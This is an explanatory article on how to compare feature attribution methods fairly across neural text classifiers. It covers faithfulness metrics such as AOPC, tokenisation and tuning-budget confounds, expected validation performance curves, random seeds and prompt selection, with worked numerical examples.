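# Comparing explanation methods across neural text classifiers: controlling for tuning effort and tokenisation

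## What is being compared, and what can distort the result

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which turn the text into numbers and pass them through layers of learned weights. A person cannot tell from those weights why the classifier chose a label, so researchers developed feature attribution methods, which score how important each piece of the input is to one prediction. Software usually shows the scores as coloured highlights over the words.

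Different attribution methods often disagree. *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) shows a tweet whose words receive visibly different scores from different methods, although the classifier is the same. Researchers run comparative studies to find out which method to trust, or which type of classifier is best suited to explanation.

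A study comparing explanation methods across classifiers can reach a wrong conclusion if one classifier's hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate) were tuned for longer than another's. The same can happen if the classifiers used different tokenisers, the programs that split text into the units a model reads. Either difference is a confound, meaning a factor that differs between the things compared and could itself produce the observed difference.

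### From a sentence to a score

Before a classifier estimates the probability that a review is negative, a cleaning script usually processes it. The script may lowercase the text, strip punctuation or drop very common words. For example, it might turn "The ending was unconvincing!" into "the ending was unconvincing". A system that keeps the exclamation mark has one more piece of text to score, and a clue to the writer's mood that the cleaned version has lost.

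A word-level tokeniser splits "the ending was unconvincing" into four tokens. A subword tokeniser, which splits rarer words into fragments, might return six: "the", "ending", "was", "un", "convinc" and "ing". Attribution methods give each token one score, and a token may be a word, a subword or a character (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022, *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*). Two systems can therefore produce explanations of different lengths for the same sentence.

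The tokens then enter a classifier, which usually belongs to one of four families. A convolutional network slides small filters over windows of neighbouring tokens and keeps each filter's strongest response. A recurrent network, most often an LSTM (long short-term memory network), processes the tokens in order and updates a running summary. A fine-tuned transformer, in which each token's representation draws on all the others, learns first from a large body of text and then from labelled examples. A prompted language model needs no further training. The developer places the review inside a written instruction and takes the label from the model's probabilities for the next word.

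Classifiers can differ at this link in more than their architecture. Developers choose hyperparameters for the networks they train, and may search longer for one network than for another. The seed, a number that fixes the random parts of training, may also differ. For a prompted model, developers instead choose the wording of the instruction and any worked examples in it. The classifiers may also differ in accuracy. On e-SNLI, a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, Atanasova and colleagues' transformer reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.892, against 0.793 for their LSTM and 0.768 for their convolutional network. Matching accuracy would not remove the problem entirely, since equally accurate models can still yield different explanations.

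An attribution method now scores the tokens, and here too there are four main families:

- Attention methods take the weights with which a network mixes its token representations and treat them as importance scores.
- Gradient methods measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token.
- Perturbation methods delete, mask or replace tokens and record how the output changes.
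- Relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the layers, dividing it at each unit among the inputs that contributed to it.

The boundaries between types of explanation method are not firm. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on many altered copies of the sentence. Atanasova and colleagues put it in a separate class, explanation by simplification, whereas Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, count it as a perturbation method. Shapley methods, which average a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens, also work by perturbation. A provider that keeps a model's weights private rules out methods based on attention, gradients and relevance propagation. When the weights are available, researchers have more methods to choose from than they used to. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing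 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers have recently adapted most of these methods to decoder-only models, the type behind current chat systems.

The same explanation method may run with different settings on two systems. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a reference input to the real one. In computer vision the reference is usually a black image, according to *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022), but for text the researcher must choose a reference text.

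The raw scores often need merging before use. BERT, the transformer in Atanasova and colleagues' study, represents each token with 768 numbers, and a gradient method returns a value for each. Averaging these values gave some of the worst explanations in the study, while taking their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) gave some of the best. If the tokeniser splits "unconvincing" into three fragments, a researcher who wants one score for the word must also merge the fragments' scores. Adding them favours words with many fragments, but taking the largest does not.

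### Faithfulness and plausibility

The last link is a score for the explanation itself, which may measure faithfulness or plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, or how well it matches what they would highlight themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing the two is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that is persuasive but wrong about the model's reasoning.

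Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would indicate a correct answer, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any answer. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement of an explanation nor human-provided gold labels. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Sun makes the same distinction between faithfulness and plausibility and adds utility, which is whether the explanation helps a user reach a goal.

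### Measuring faithfulness by removal

Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so most automatic tests of faithfulness rely on erasure. If the words an explanation highlights mattered, removing them should change the output. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek et al., 2015) applied this idea to images, and *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain et al., 2019), a benchmark with human-marked evidence for seven language datasets, applied it to text.

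The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for input *x*, for example the probability of the predicted label, and let *x* consist of *N* pieces. An ordering *r* fixes which piece goes first, which second, and so on. Then

$$
\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,r)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[f(x)-f\big(x \text{ without the first } i \text{ pieces of } r\big)\Big].
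$$

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when *r* runs from the highest attribution score to the lowest. Higher is better because a large value means the output fell early, as it should if the top-scored pieces mattered. In Edin and colleagues' version, sufficiency is the AOPC when *r* runs from the lowest score to the highest. Removing the lowest *i* pieces leaves the top *N* − *i*, so each step tests whether the top pieces alone preserve the output. Lower is better because a small value means the output fell little.

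Suppose, with invented numbers, that a word-level classifier gives the review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and that an attribution method ranks the words in the order "unconvincing", "ending", "was", "the".

| Words removed | Output, highest-scored first | Fall | Output, lowest-scored first | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
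| 3 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Comprehensiveness is (0.40 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.475, and sufficiency is (0.00 + 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.155.

Scores published under these names do not always measure the same quantity. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) found that papers throughout the explanation literature use the same term for different formulas and different terms for the same formula. Sufficiency needs particular care because some papers subtract the fall from one, so that higher is better. The example would then score 0.845 instead of 0.155, and a reader who assumed the wrong convention would reverse the ranking.

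Papers also differ in how they average. DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, rather than one token at a time, and count the untouched input as an extra step. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) includes the same extra step when it states Samek and colleagues' image measure. That step adds nothing to the sum but raises the divisor, which would lower the comprehensiveness in the example from 0.475 to 0.38. Atanasova and colleagues mask between 0% and 100% of the tokens in steps of ten percentage points and compute an area from the classifier's performance. Their printed formula uses the fall in performance, which would make a larger area better, but they treat lower values in their results as better.

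Researchers must also choose how to remove a token. Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with the mask token for BERT, but GPT-2 has no mask token, so for that model they used the end-of-text token instead.

### Three questions that need different controls

Explanation methods are easiest to compare on one fixed model, because the weights, tokeniser and tuning are the same for every method. The methods' own settings, the merging of scores and the removal procedure are then the main things that can distort the result. DeYoung and colleagues compared methods this way on film reviews, using a BERT model that fed an LSTM. LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, simple gradients 0.142 and attention 0.129, against 0.058 for random scores.

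A ranking of explanation methods may not carry over to another model or dataset. *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (2021) tested models that predict text rather than classify it. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did consistently well on a transformer but mostly failed on two recurrent architectures. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranks explanation methods on ten faithfulness measures. Feature ablation, a perturbation method, had a mean rank of 5.1 for a transformer on IMDb film reviews and 8.5 for a transformer on AG News articles.

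Another reason for caution with recent rankings is that some come from papers introducing one of the ranked methods. *DeepFaith* reports that its new method matches or beats every baseline on the text tasks, and *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports the best results for its own method on BERT and the much larger Llama-2. Both results may well be right, but a reader should check whether the rival methods were tuned as carefully as the new one.

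Comparing how faithfully one method explains different architectures is harder, because everything before the attribution method may differ. Atanasova and colleagues found that the convolutional network had the highest faithfulness scores for seven of nine methods, and suggested that its simple architecture was the reason. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*, similarly attribute the lower faithfulness of transformer explanations to the architecture's large number of parameters. To support such a claim, a study has to rule out tuning, seeds, cleaning and tokenisation as causes. It also has to account for the scale of the score, since Edin and colleagues show that the lowest and highest possible AOPC vary from model to model.

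Systems can also be compared on plausibility, meaning how well their explanations agree with human highlights, and this ranking can contradict a faithfulness ranking of the same systems. On DeYoung and colleagues' film reviews, attention agreed best with the human highlights, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, although LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, a measure of faithfulness. The same reversal occurs between architectures, as in Atanasova and colleagues' results on e-SNLI for one gradient method (the gradient multiplied by the input and combined using the L2 norm):

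| Classifier | Agreement with human highlights (higher is better) | Faithfulness area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.624 | 37.05 |
| Convolutional network | 0.580 | 31.55 |
| LSTM | 0.511 | 37.95 |

The transformer scores highest on agreement with the annotators, and the convolutional network scores highest on faithfulness. Accuracy may partly explain the transformer's agreement score, as it was also the best classifier, and Atanasova and colleagues suggest that better performance goes with closer agreement. The LSTM does not fit that pattern, because it was more accurate than the convolutional network on e-SNLI but agreed less with the annotators.

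To compare explanations with human highlights, a researcher needs scores for the units the annotators marked, normally whole words. If people rate the explanations instead, the researcher must also control how the explanations are displayed. Schuff and colleagues showed crowdworkers sentences with random highlight intensities and asked how important a word had been to the model. Word length influenced the answers, even though the colour already showed the importance.

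### How tuning and tokenisation mislead

Atanasova and colleagues' comparison of architectures shows how tuning can confound a result. They searched over six hyperparameters for the convolutional network, including its filter widths and dropout rate, but only over the learning rate and warm-up period for BERT. Such a small search is normal for BERT, and nothing in the study indicates that the unequal search produced the difference in faithfulness. But because the architecture and the search changed together, we cannot separate their effects using these results.

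Tokenisation can change both scores even when two classifiers respond identically to the removal of any whole word. Suppose a second classifier reads the invented review as six tokens, with "unconvincing" split into three fragments. It depends on that word exactly as much as the word-level classifier does, and its output changes only once all three fragments have been removed. With the fragments ranked first, the successive falls in output are 0, 0, 0.40, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50. They add up to 1.90, as before, but the divisor is now six, so comprehensiveness drops from 0.475 to 0.317. Sufficiency improves, falling from 0.155 to 0.137. A reader given only comprehensiveness would conclude that the word-level classifier is more faithfully explained, and a reader given only sufficiency would conclude the opposite.

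## Giving each classifier the same tuning effort

The accuracy that researchers report for a classifier is usually the best of several training runs with different hyperparameters, so a longer search tends to produce a higher score even if the classifier is no better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five randomly chosen configurations of one classifier reach validation accuracies of 0.78, 0.82, 0.86, 0.90 and 0.92. A researcher who tries all five will report 0.92, while one who tries a single configuration at random will report 0.856 on average. If these two results appeared under different classifier names, readers would see a gap of more than six points that came only from the difference in tuning effort.

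New models often gain an advantage over their baselines because researchers tune the model they are proposing but run the older model with its default settings or copy its score from an earlier paper. A study that then compares the models' explanations has the same problem, because hyperparameters can affect explanations as well as accuracy.

According to *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization*, an early survey, comparisons of classifiers are reliable only when the same author runs all the experiments under carefully controlled conditions. Many papers still don't meet this standard. For example, *G-Loss* (2026) proposes a graph-based way to fine-tune language models and takes all its baseline scores from published results. It claims a new record of 96.65% on R52, a collection of Reuters news articles in 52 classes, using RoBERTa-large. But *Are We Really Making Much Progress in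 Text Classification?* (Scherp, Diera and colleagues, 2022) reported 97.13% with plain BERT-base, a smaller and older model, after adjusting its learning rate (the size of each update to the weights). If both papers used the standard split of R52 into training and test articles, the new method did not set a record.

### How far tuning moves published scores

Scherp and colleagues have kept their review up to date, and it now covers methods published up to May 2026. They collected the accuracies that different papers report for the same BERT-base model on the same datasets, and added runs of their own. These are the results on Ohsumed, a set of medical abstracts in 23 disease classes:

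| Learning rate | Accuracy (%) | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 71.46 | Scherp and colleagues |
| 0.00005 | 65.71 | Earlier paper |
| 0.000035 | 73.54 | Scherp and colleagues |
| 0.00002 | 70.53 | Earlier paper, special text preprocessing |
| 0.00001 | 68.74 | Earlier paper |
| 0.00001 | 70.5 | Earlier paper |
| Not reported | 60.46 | Earlier paper, special text preprocessing |

The highest and lowest scores are 13 points apart. Scherp and colleagues suspect that poorly chosen hyperparameters, such as too high a learning rate, caused the lowest score, though the unusual preprocessing may also have contributed. In their own runs they kept the preprocessing, batch size and tuning effort the same, so the two-point gap between those runs is better evidence about the learning rate. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, gained 2.6 points on Ohsumed when they lowered its learning rate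 from 0.00005 to 0.000045. The learning rate cannot explain all the differences between scores, since two papers that both used 0.00005 for BERT-base differ by almost six points.

Simple models also do better than many papers imply. In the review, logistic regression on TF-IDF features (word counts weighted towards words that appear in few documents) beats TextGCN, a well-known graph neural network, on four of five datasets. A linear support vector machine with default settings scores 97.49% on an eight-class set of Reuters articles, against 98.03% for BERT-base. The gap is wider on short film reviews, where it scores 76.36% against BERT-base's 86.61%. Scherp and colleagues think word order matters more for sentiment, and a model that only counts words or short phrases captures little of it.

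For example, *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish classifier for several kinds of unsafe text. Logistic regression with tuned decision thresholds reached a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over classes) of 0.868 on validation data, against 0.911 for a fine-tuned Polish BERT model. On text from a different source, the scores were 0.462 and 0.496. The thresholds for the two models came from slightly different data, so the gaps are approximate, but the gaps are small enough that failing to include or tune the baseline would be a serious omission.

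The review did not give each classifier the same tuning budget either. Scherp and colleagues searched by hand over learning rates and batch sizes for the transformers, left the support vector machine at its default settings, and took many other scores from the literature. The review shows that tuning can produce differences as large as those between published methods, but it does not establish exactly how the methods would rank after equal tuning.

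### Expected validation performance

*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting a curve of expected validation performance instead of a single best score. The curve shows the best validation score a researcher should expect after trying *n* configurations, for every *n* up to the number actually tried. It needs no additional training, because it uses scores the search has already produced.

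Let *V* be the score of one randomly chosen configuration. The best of *n* independent trials is at most *v* only if all *n* trials score at most *v*, which has probability *P*(*V* ≤ *v*)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that all *n* trials fall below *v* leaves the probability that the best score is exactly *v*. The expected best score is therefore

$$
\hat{E}[\text{best of } n]=\sum_{v} v\,\Big[\hat{P}(V\le v)^n-\hat{P}(V<v)^n\Big],
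$$

where the sum runs over the observed scores and each probability is the share of trials at or below *v*, or strictly below it.

Suppose the classifier from the start of this section is B, and the five random trials of another classifier, A, scored 0.86, 0.87, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.89. For *n* = 1 the formula gives the mean, so A leads by 0.876 to 0.856. For *n* = 5, the formula needs the probability that each score is the best of five. Four fifths of A's trials scored 0.88 or less and two fifths scored less than 0.88, so A's best score is exactly 0.88 with probability 0.8⁵ − 0.4⁵ = 0.317. It is 0.89 with probability 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.672, and one of the two lower scores with probability 0.010. Weighting each score by its probability gives 0.887 for A. The same calculation gives 0.910 for B, so B leads when *n* = 5.

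The table also shows an alternative estimate, which the discussion of bias below explains.

| Trials (*n*) | A | B | A, unbiased | B, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| 2 | 0.882 | 0.885 | 0.883 | 0.892 |
| 3 | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.886 | 0.908 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.916 |
| 5 | 0.887 | 0.910 | 0.890 | 0.920 |

Dodge and colleagues found a similar crossover with real classifiers. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network on film-review sentences with five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, and the convolutional network was better after that. The best accuracy was 39.8% for logistic regression and 40.5% for the convolutional network. Readers given only these two numbers would not know that the ranking depends on the budget.

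The curve can also help readers estimate how much tuning an earlier study did. Dodge and colleagues applied it to four models from the paper that introduced SciTail, a dataset about whether one sentence supports another. A simple word-overlap baseline needed about two trials to match its published accuracy, while the paper's own graph-based model needed about 20. With more trials, every model improved substantially on its published score. The SciTail paper did not report its search ranges, so these estimates depend on the ranges Dodge and colleagues chose, but they are consistent with little tuning of the baseline.

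The formula assumes the trials are independent draws from the same distribution, as in random search. It does not apply to scores from manual search or from Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next configuration.

### Bias and uncertainty in the curve

Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average for every budget above one trial, unless all configurations score the same. The formula treats the *n* trials as draws with replacement from the observed scores. Five such draws from B's five scores miss the top score of 0.92 with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the estimate falls below 0.92. But the best score from B's five actual trials, 0.92, is by definition an unbiased estimate of the expected best of five.

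Their alternative draws without replacement. With *B* observed scores in ascending order, it gives the *j*-th score the weight

$$
\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{B}{n}.
$$

In the example, the unbiased estimate for five trials is higher than the original estimate by 0.010 for classifier B and 0.003 for classifier A. The original formula can therefore underestimate a classifier more when its scores vary widely. Tang and colleagues showed that this can lead to the wrong ranking by simulating searches for a simple feed-forward network and an LSTM on Reuters articles. With 25 trials per model, the average estimate was higher for the feed-forward network at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM had the higher true expected score.

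A downward bias is sometimes useful. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) points out that if an estimate with this bias still exceeds a baseline, we can be more confident that the tuned method is better. This argument works for a fixed baseline but is weaker when the researcher has tuned both classifiers, since the bias may be larger for one of them.

The original group replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021). They accepted the proof but showed that the unbiased estimate varies more from one search to another. They ran 100 trials of a convolutional network and of a linear classifier on word embeddings, then repeatedly drew smaller searches of 15 to 30 trials from the results. The unbiased estimate wrongly ranked the linear classifier first more often than the original estimate did. They therefore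 recommend the original formula. It also had a smaller average error in their simulations, so it seems a reasonable default, but neither formula can make up for a search that was too short.

In *Show Your Work with Confidence*, Lourie, Cho and He (2023) show how serious that problem can be, using two samples of 25 trials from the same searches that Tang and colleagues had run. In one sample, the LSTM overtook the feed-forward network after 20 trials by the original estimate and after 13 by the unbiased estimate. In the other sample, the LSTM never overtook. Neither curve would have alerted a researcher to the contradiction. Bootstrap resampling, the usual remedy, does not work well here. Tang and colleagues found that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20.

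Lourie and colleagues instead draw a confidence band around the whole curve. They start with upper and lower limits on *F*(*v*), the probability that a single trial scores at most *v*. Raising these limits to the power *k* gives limits on the same probability for the best of *k* trials, and the scores at which these new limits reach one half are the edges of the band for the median. They prefer the median to the mean because half of all searches score above it and half below, and because a rare extreme score cannot distort it.

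The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a rougher version of the calculation that can easily be done by hand. With *B* trials and 80% confidence, the true *F* is within √(ln 10 / (2*B*)) of the observed share of trials at every score. For five trials, this margin is 0.48. All of A's trials scored 0.89 or less, but the true probability that a trial does so could be as low as 0.52. The probability that two trials both do so could then be only 0.27, so the median best of two could be well above 0.89. Five trials per classifier are therefore far too few to show that B overtakes A.

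The limits that Lourie and colleagues recommend are tighter for high scores, but still require many trials. In their tests with DeBERTaV3, a transformer similar to BERT, covering the first *k* trials of the curve at 80% confidence took about 6.25 × *k* trials. A claim about the best of 20 trials would therefore need about 125 trials for each classifier. A large difference may show up with fewer trials. With 48 trials each, the bands for DeBERTaV3 and its predecessor DeBERTa did not overlap, which Lourie and colleagues count as strong evidence that DeBERTaV3 is better at every budget.

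### Three meanings of an equal budget

Researchers can equalise the number of tuning trials, the computation used for them, or the range of settings they search. Each choice can favour a different classifier.

| What is equal | Which classifier tends to gain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | One that is expensive to train, or has few settings that matter | Its higher cost per trial does not count against it, and random search finds good settings quickly |
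| Computation or time | One that is cheap to train | It gets more trials for the same cost |
| Width of the search space | One that works well across a wide range of settings | Few of its trials land on bad settings |

Suppose classifier A takes one minute to train and classifier B takes five. If each gets five trials, B leads 0.910 to 0.887. If each gets five minutes, B has time for only one trial and A leads 0.887 to 0.856. The appropriate comparison depends on whether training time matters to the question being studied.

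Dodge and colleagues give a real example with time as the budget. They trained a sentiment classifier on three types of word representation: GloVe, which gives each word one fixed vector; ELMo, which computes vectors from context, with its weights frozen; and ELMo with its weights trained further, or fine-tuned. GloVe was best for budgets under two hours, frozen ELMo for budgets between about six hours and one day, and fine-tuned ELMo for a budget of ten days. An earlier paper had preferred frozen ELMo, but its conclusion held only for the middle range of budgets.

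Measuring tuning effort by time can also bias the comparison, because time depends on the hardware. In the comparison of sentiment classifiers in *Show Your Work*, one trial took 39 seconds for the convolutional network on a GPU and 1.56 seconds for logistic regression on a CPU. This 25-to-1 ratio would be different if both had run on the same hardware. Counting arithmetic operations avoids this problem, but ignores how efficiently each program uses the machine.

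The number of trials needed also depends on how many hyperparameters really matter. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, trained 1,024 configurations in each of three settings, including DeBERTaV3 on a sentence-pair classification task. They found that the error rate behaves simply near the best settings. If we ignore the noise from random seeds, the probability that one trial has an error rate of at most *y* is

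$$
F(y)=\left(\frac{y-\alpha}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2},
$$

where α is the lowest achievable error rate, β is the upper end of the fitted range, and γ is the effective number of hyperparameters. The probability of landing within the best tenth of the range is 0.1 when γ is 2, but only 0.01 when γ is 4. Random search would need ten trials on average to get there in the first case and 100 in the second. Equal trial counts would thus leave the classifier with four effective hyperparameters much further from its best.

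A researcher can estimate these quantities from a moderate search. Lourie and colleagues extrapolated the full 1,024-trial curves from 48 trials, with much narrower confidence bands than their earlier method gives. The extrapolation depends on the formula fitting the data, and the researcher must judge by eye where the fit begins, so it is better for checking whether a search was long enough than for comparing classifiers with similar performance.

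Equal width is the hardest of the three to define. A convolutional network has filter widths to choose and BERT does not, so the two search spaces cannot be identical. Previous experience also makes some searches much more efficient. Scherp and colleagues searched learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, a common range for fine-tuning transformers. For DeBERTaV3, Lourie and colleagues sampled from 0.000001 to 0.001 on a logarithmic scale. Only about 23% of draws from the wider range would land in the narrower one. A researcher who uses the narrow range for a transformer and a wide range for a less familiar network gives the transformer the benefit of other people's years of tuning, even if both models get the same number of trials. Dodge and colleagues doubt that there is a simple way to correct for this advantage.

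They do offer a rule for comparing results with different budgets. If a classifier with a small budget beats one with a large budget, the conclusion holds, because tuning the winner more would only widen its lead. If the classifier with the large budget wins, the cause may be the classifier, the budget or both. Readers need to know the budgets to apply this rule, but papers have often left them out. Of 50 randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a leading conference on language processing, 74% reported at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 8% the ranges searched.

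The safest design is to fix the hyperparameter ranges in advance, use random search for every classifier, and plot the results against both the number of trials and the computation used. If the same classifier leads on both plots, it matters little whether an equal budget means equal trials or equal computation. Otherwise, the researcher has to say which budget the claim refers to.

### Seeds as part of the search

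The random seed also affects the result of a trial, and researchers disagree about how to treat it. Bethard (2022) argues in *We need to talk about random seeds* that the seed is a hyperparameter like any other. He reviewed 85 papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on language processing, and judged that 48 of them used seeds in a risky way.

| Use of seeds | Papers | Bethard's judgement |
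|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best model | 12 | Safe |
| Combining several models into one | 13 | Safe |
| Measuring sensitivity to the seed | 12 | Safe |
| One fixed seed throughout | 24 | Risky |
| Comparing models by varying only the seed | 24 | Risky |

A fixed seed may suit one classifier and not another, and it does not guarantee repeatable results, since some software varies between runs on graphics processors. Bethard objects to varying only the seed because doing so samples a narrow slice of the models that an architecture can produce. To compare the best possible models, he recommends tuning the seed along with the other hyperparameters, then resampling the test set to measure uncertainty. To compare whole families of models, he recommends varying all the hyperparameters together.

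He sampled only papers from 2015 to 2021 that mention "random seed" and classified them alone, so the exact proportions may not hold for the field. The judgement on seed-only comparisons is also open to dispute, since other researchers had recommended them as an improvement on single scores. Repeating a well-tuned configuration with several seeds shows how much of a result was luck, but not whether the tuning was fair.

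A practical compromise for comparing explanations is to draw a new seed for every trial in the search, then retrain the chosen configuration with several more seeds. Every classifier should get the same number of these extra runs, and the researcher should report all of them, because reporting only the best would amount to additional tuning.

### Prompts and examples as hyperparameters

For a prompted classifier, every combination of wording, worked examples and example order that the developer scores on labelled data is a trial. A developer who scores every combination of four wordings, five sets of examples and three orders has run 60 trials. Comparing the best of them with a fine-tuned model at default settings would be as unfair as the comparisons described above.

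The choice of examples alone can make a large difference. In results that Scherp and colleagues collected, GPT-3.5 scored 91.58% on the eight-class Reuters articles with 16 examples per class, and 95.57% when a separate RoBERTa-large model selected the examples. The resources used by the selecting model should then count toward the budget too, and if that model has been fine-tuned on the task, a practitioner could use it as the classifier instead.

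Earlier studies found that changing only the order of the examples in a prompt could take a model from state-of-the-art accuracy to random guessing. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, suspected that some of these studies had confused the effects of order with those of other choices. They tested four prompted models of up to 13 billion parameters on seven text classification datasets. They varied each source of randomness, such as order, across ten settings while holding the others fixed, and repeated this for 20 combinations of the others. They then averaged the standard deviations from the repeats to measure the effect of order by itself.

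They then subtracted the standard deviation due to the other sources and divided by the overall standard deviation. Suppose order contributes 3 points, the other sources contribute 4, and the overall standard deviation is 5. The importance score is then (3 − 4) / 5 = −0.2. A score above zero means that order contributes more than all the other sources together.

By this measure, Pecher and colleagues found that order was not consistently important, though it mattered more on tasks with more classes. Using more examples made the choice of examples matter less, but had no consistent influence on the effect of order. The prompt format changed how much the other factors mattered, though less for the larger models. Current models are much larger than the ones in this study and may be even less sensitive, but a researcher would need to test that for their own model and task.

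A fair comparison should also give both classifiers the same labelled data. In this study, each run had 1,000 labelled training examples, including 200 for validation. If a developer uses 200 labelled examples to choose a prompt, the system depends on far more labels than the few in the prompt, so a fine-tuned classifier should have access to the same labels.

Computation is harder to match, because a prompted model needs little of it to set up and more to run. According to the research that Scherp and colleagues reviewed, asking a large model to reason step by step typically adds one to three points of accuracy, while elaborate reasoning methods can use up to a hundred times as many tokens. A budget that counted only training would omit the computation used to run the model.

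### Comparing models at their best or at matched accuracy

After tuning, the researcher must decide which trained models to explain. One option is to take each classifier's best model within the agreed budget. This suits an organisation that is choosing a system to deploy and wants to know which will have the more faithful explanations once each is tuned as well as the budget allows. The comparison is between whole systems, so if the transformer is both more accurate and more faithfully explained than the convolutional network, the researcher cannot tell whether its architecture or its accuracy was responsible.

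Matching the models on accuracy is meant to isolate the effect of architecture. There is some reason to do this, since Atanasova and colleagues suggested that more accurate models agree better with human highlights. But accuracy results from training and depends partly on the architecture. If a transformer would normally be more accurate than a convolutional network, the researcher can only equalise them by changing something else, such as training the transformer for fewer epochs or picking an unusually lucky run of the convolutional network. The matched models then differ in that respect as well as in architecture, and either difference could affect the explanations.

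In the worked example, a researcher could compare the trials of classifiers A and B that both scored 0.86, but the comparison would be unnatural. That score is the worst of A's five results and the middle one of B's, and nobody who had tuned either classifier would use its 0.86 configuration.

Classifiers with equal accuracy can also behave differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on a range of language tasks. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, the standard deviation of accuracy was only 0.24 points, but two models disagreed on about 5% of the questions on average. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they disagreed on about 21%, with a standard deviation of 2.83 points. Because these models shared an architecture and pretrained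 weights, two models with different architectures may disagree at least as often, even at the same accuracy. A matched comparison should therefore report the rate of agreement and compare explanations on inputs where both models predict the same label.

Studies often call two models equivalent if their test accuracies do not differ significantly, but a small test set can hide a real difference. If we treat the two models' errors as independent, accuracies of 0.89 and 0.87 are not significantly different with 1,000 test examples but clearly are with 10,000. It is better to state in advance how large a gap is acceptable, for instance half a percentage point, and to use a test set large enough to detect a gap of that size.

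To study architecture without relying on one matched pair, a researcher can compute explanation scores for a random sample of the trials from each search and plot them against accuracy. The plot shows whether one architecture scores higher throughout the range of accuracy that both can reach, and whether the result depends on one particular pair. It also includes the ordinary configurations that a search for matching models would discard. However, it still compares models by accuracy, which is an outcome of training, so it cannot prove that architecture causes the difference.

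## Checking how training choices change explanations

Two classifiers tuned with equal effort can reach the same accuracy and still yield different explanations of the same prediction. A researcher who trains one model of each architecture may see a difference that would disappear with another random seed. The researcher has to measure how much explanations vary between models with the same architecture before attributing the difference to architecture.

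### Hyperparameters and explanations of images

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied this variation on a very large scale in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, though for images rather than text. They used a public collection of small convolutional networks, with 30,000 for each of four image datasets. The collection's creators had drawn each network's hyperparameters at random, including its optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights), learning rate and dropout rate. They kept the architecture and random seed fixed, so any difference between two networks trained for the same task came from the hyperparameters.

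Karimi and colleagues estimated the treatment effect of each hyperparameter, meaning the change it causes in an outcome. For example, they compared the predictions for one image from networks trained with the Adam optimiser with those from networks trained with other optimisers, averaging over all other hyperparameters. They then did the same for explanations from four attribution methods.

A prediction here is a list of ten probabilities and an explanation is a grid of pixel scores, so subtracting one from another does not give a single number. The researchers instead used a kernel *k*, a function that measures how similar two outputs are, and calculated the squared distance

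$$
k(a,a)-2k(a,b)+k(b,b).
$$

With their main kernel, any output has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the distance is 2 − 2*k*(*a*, *b*). This is 0 for identical outputs and approaches 2 for very different ones.

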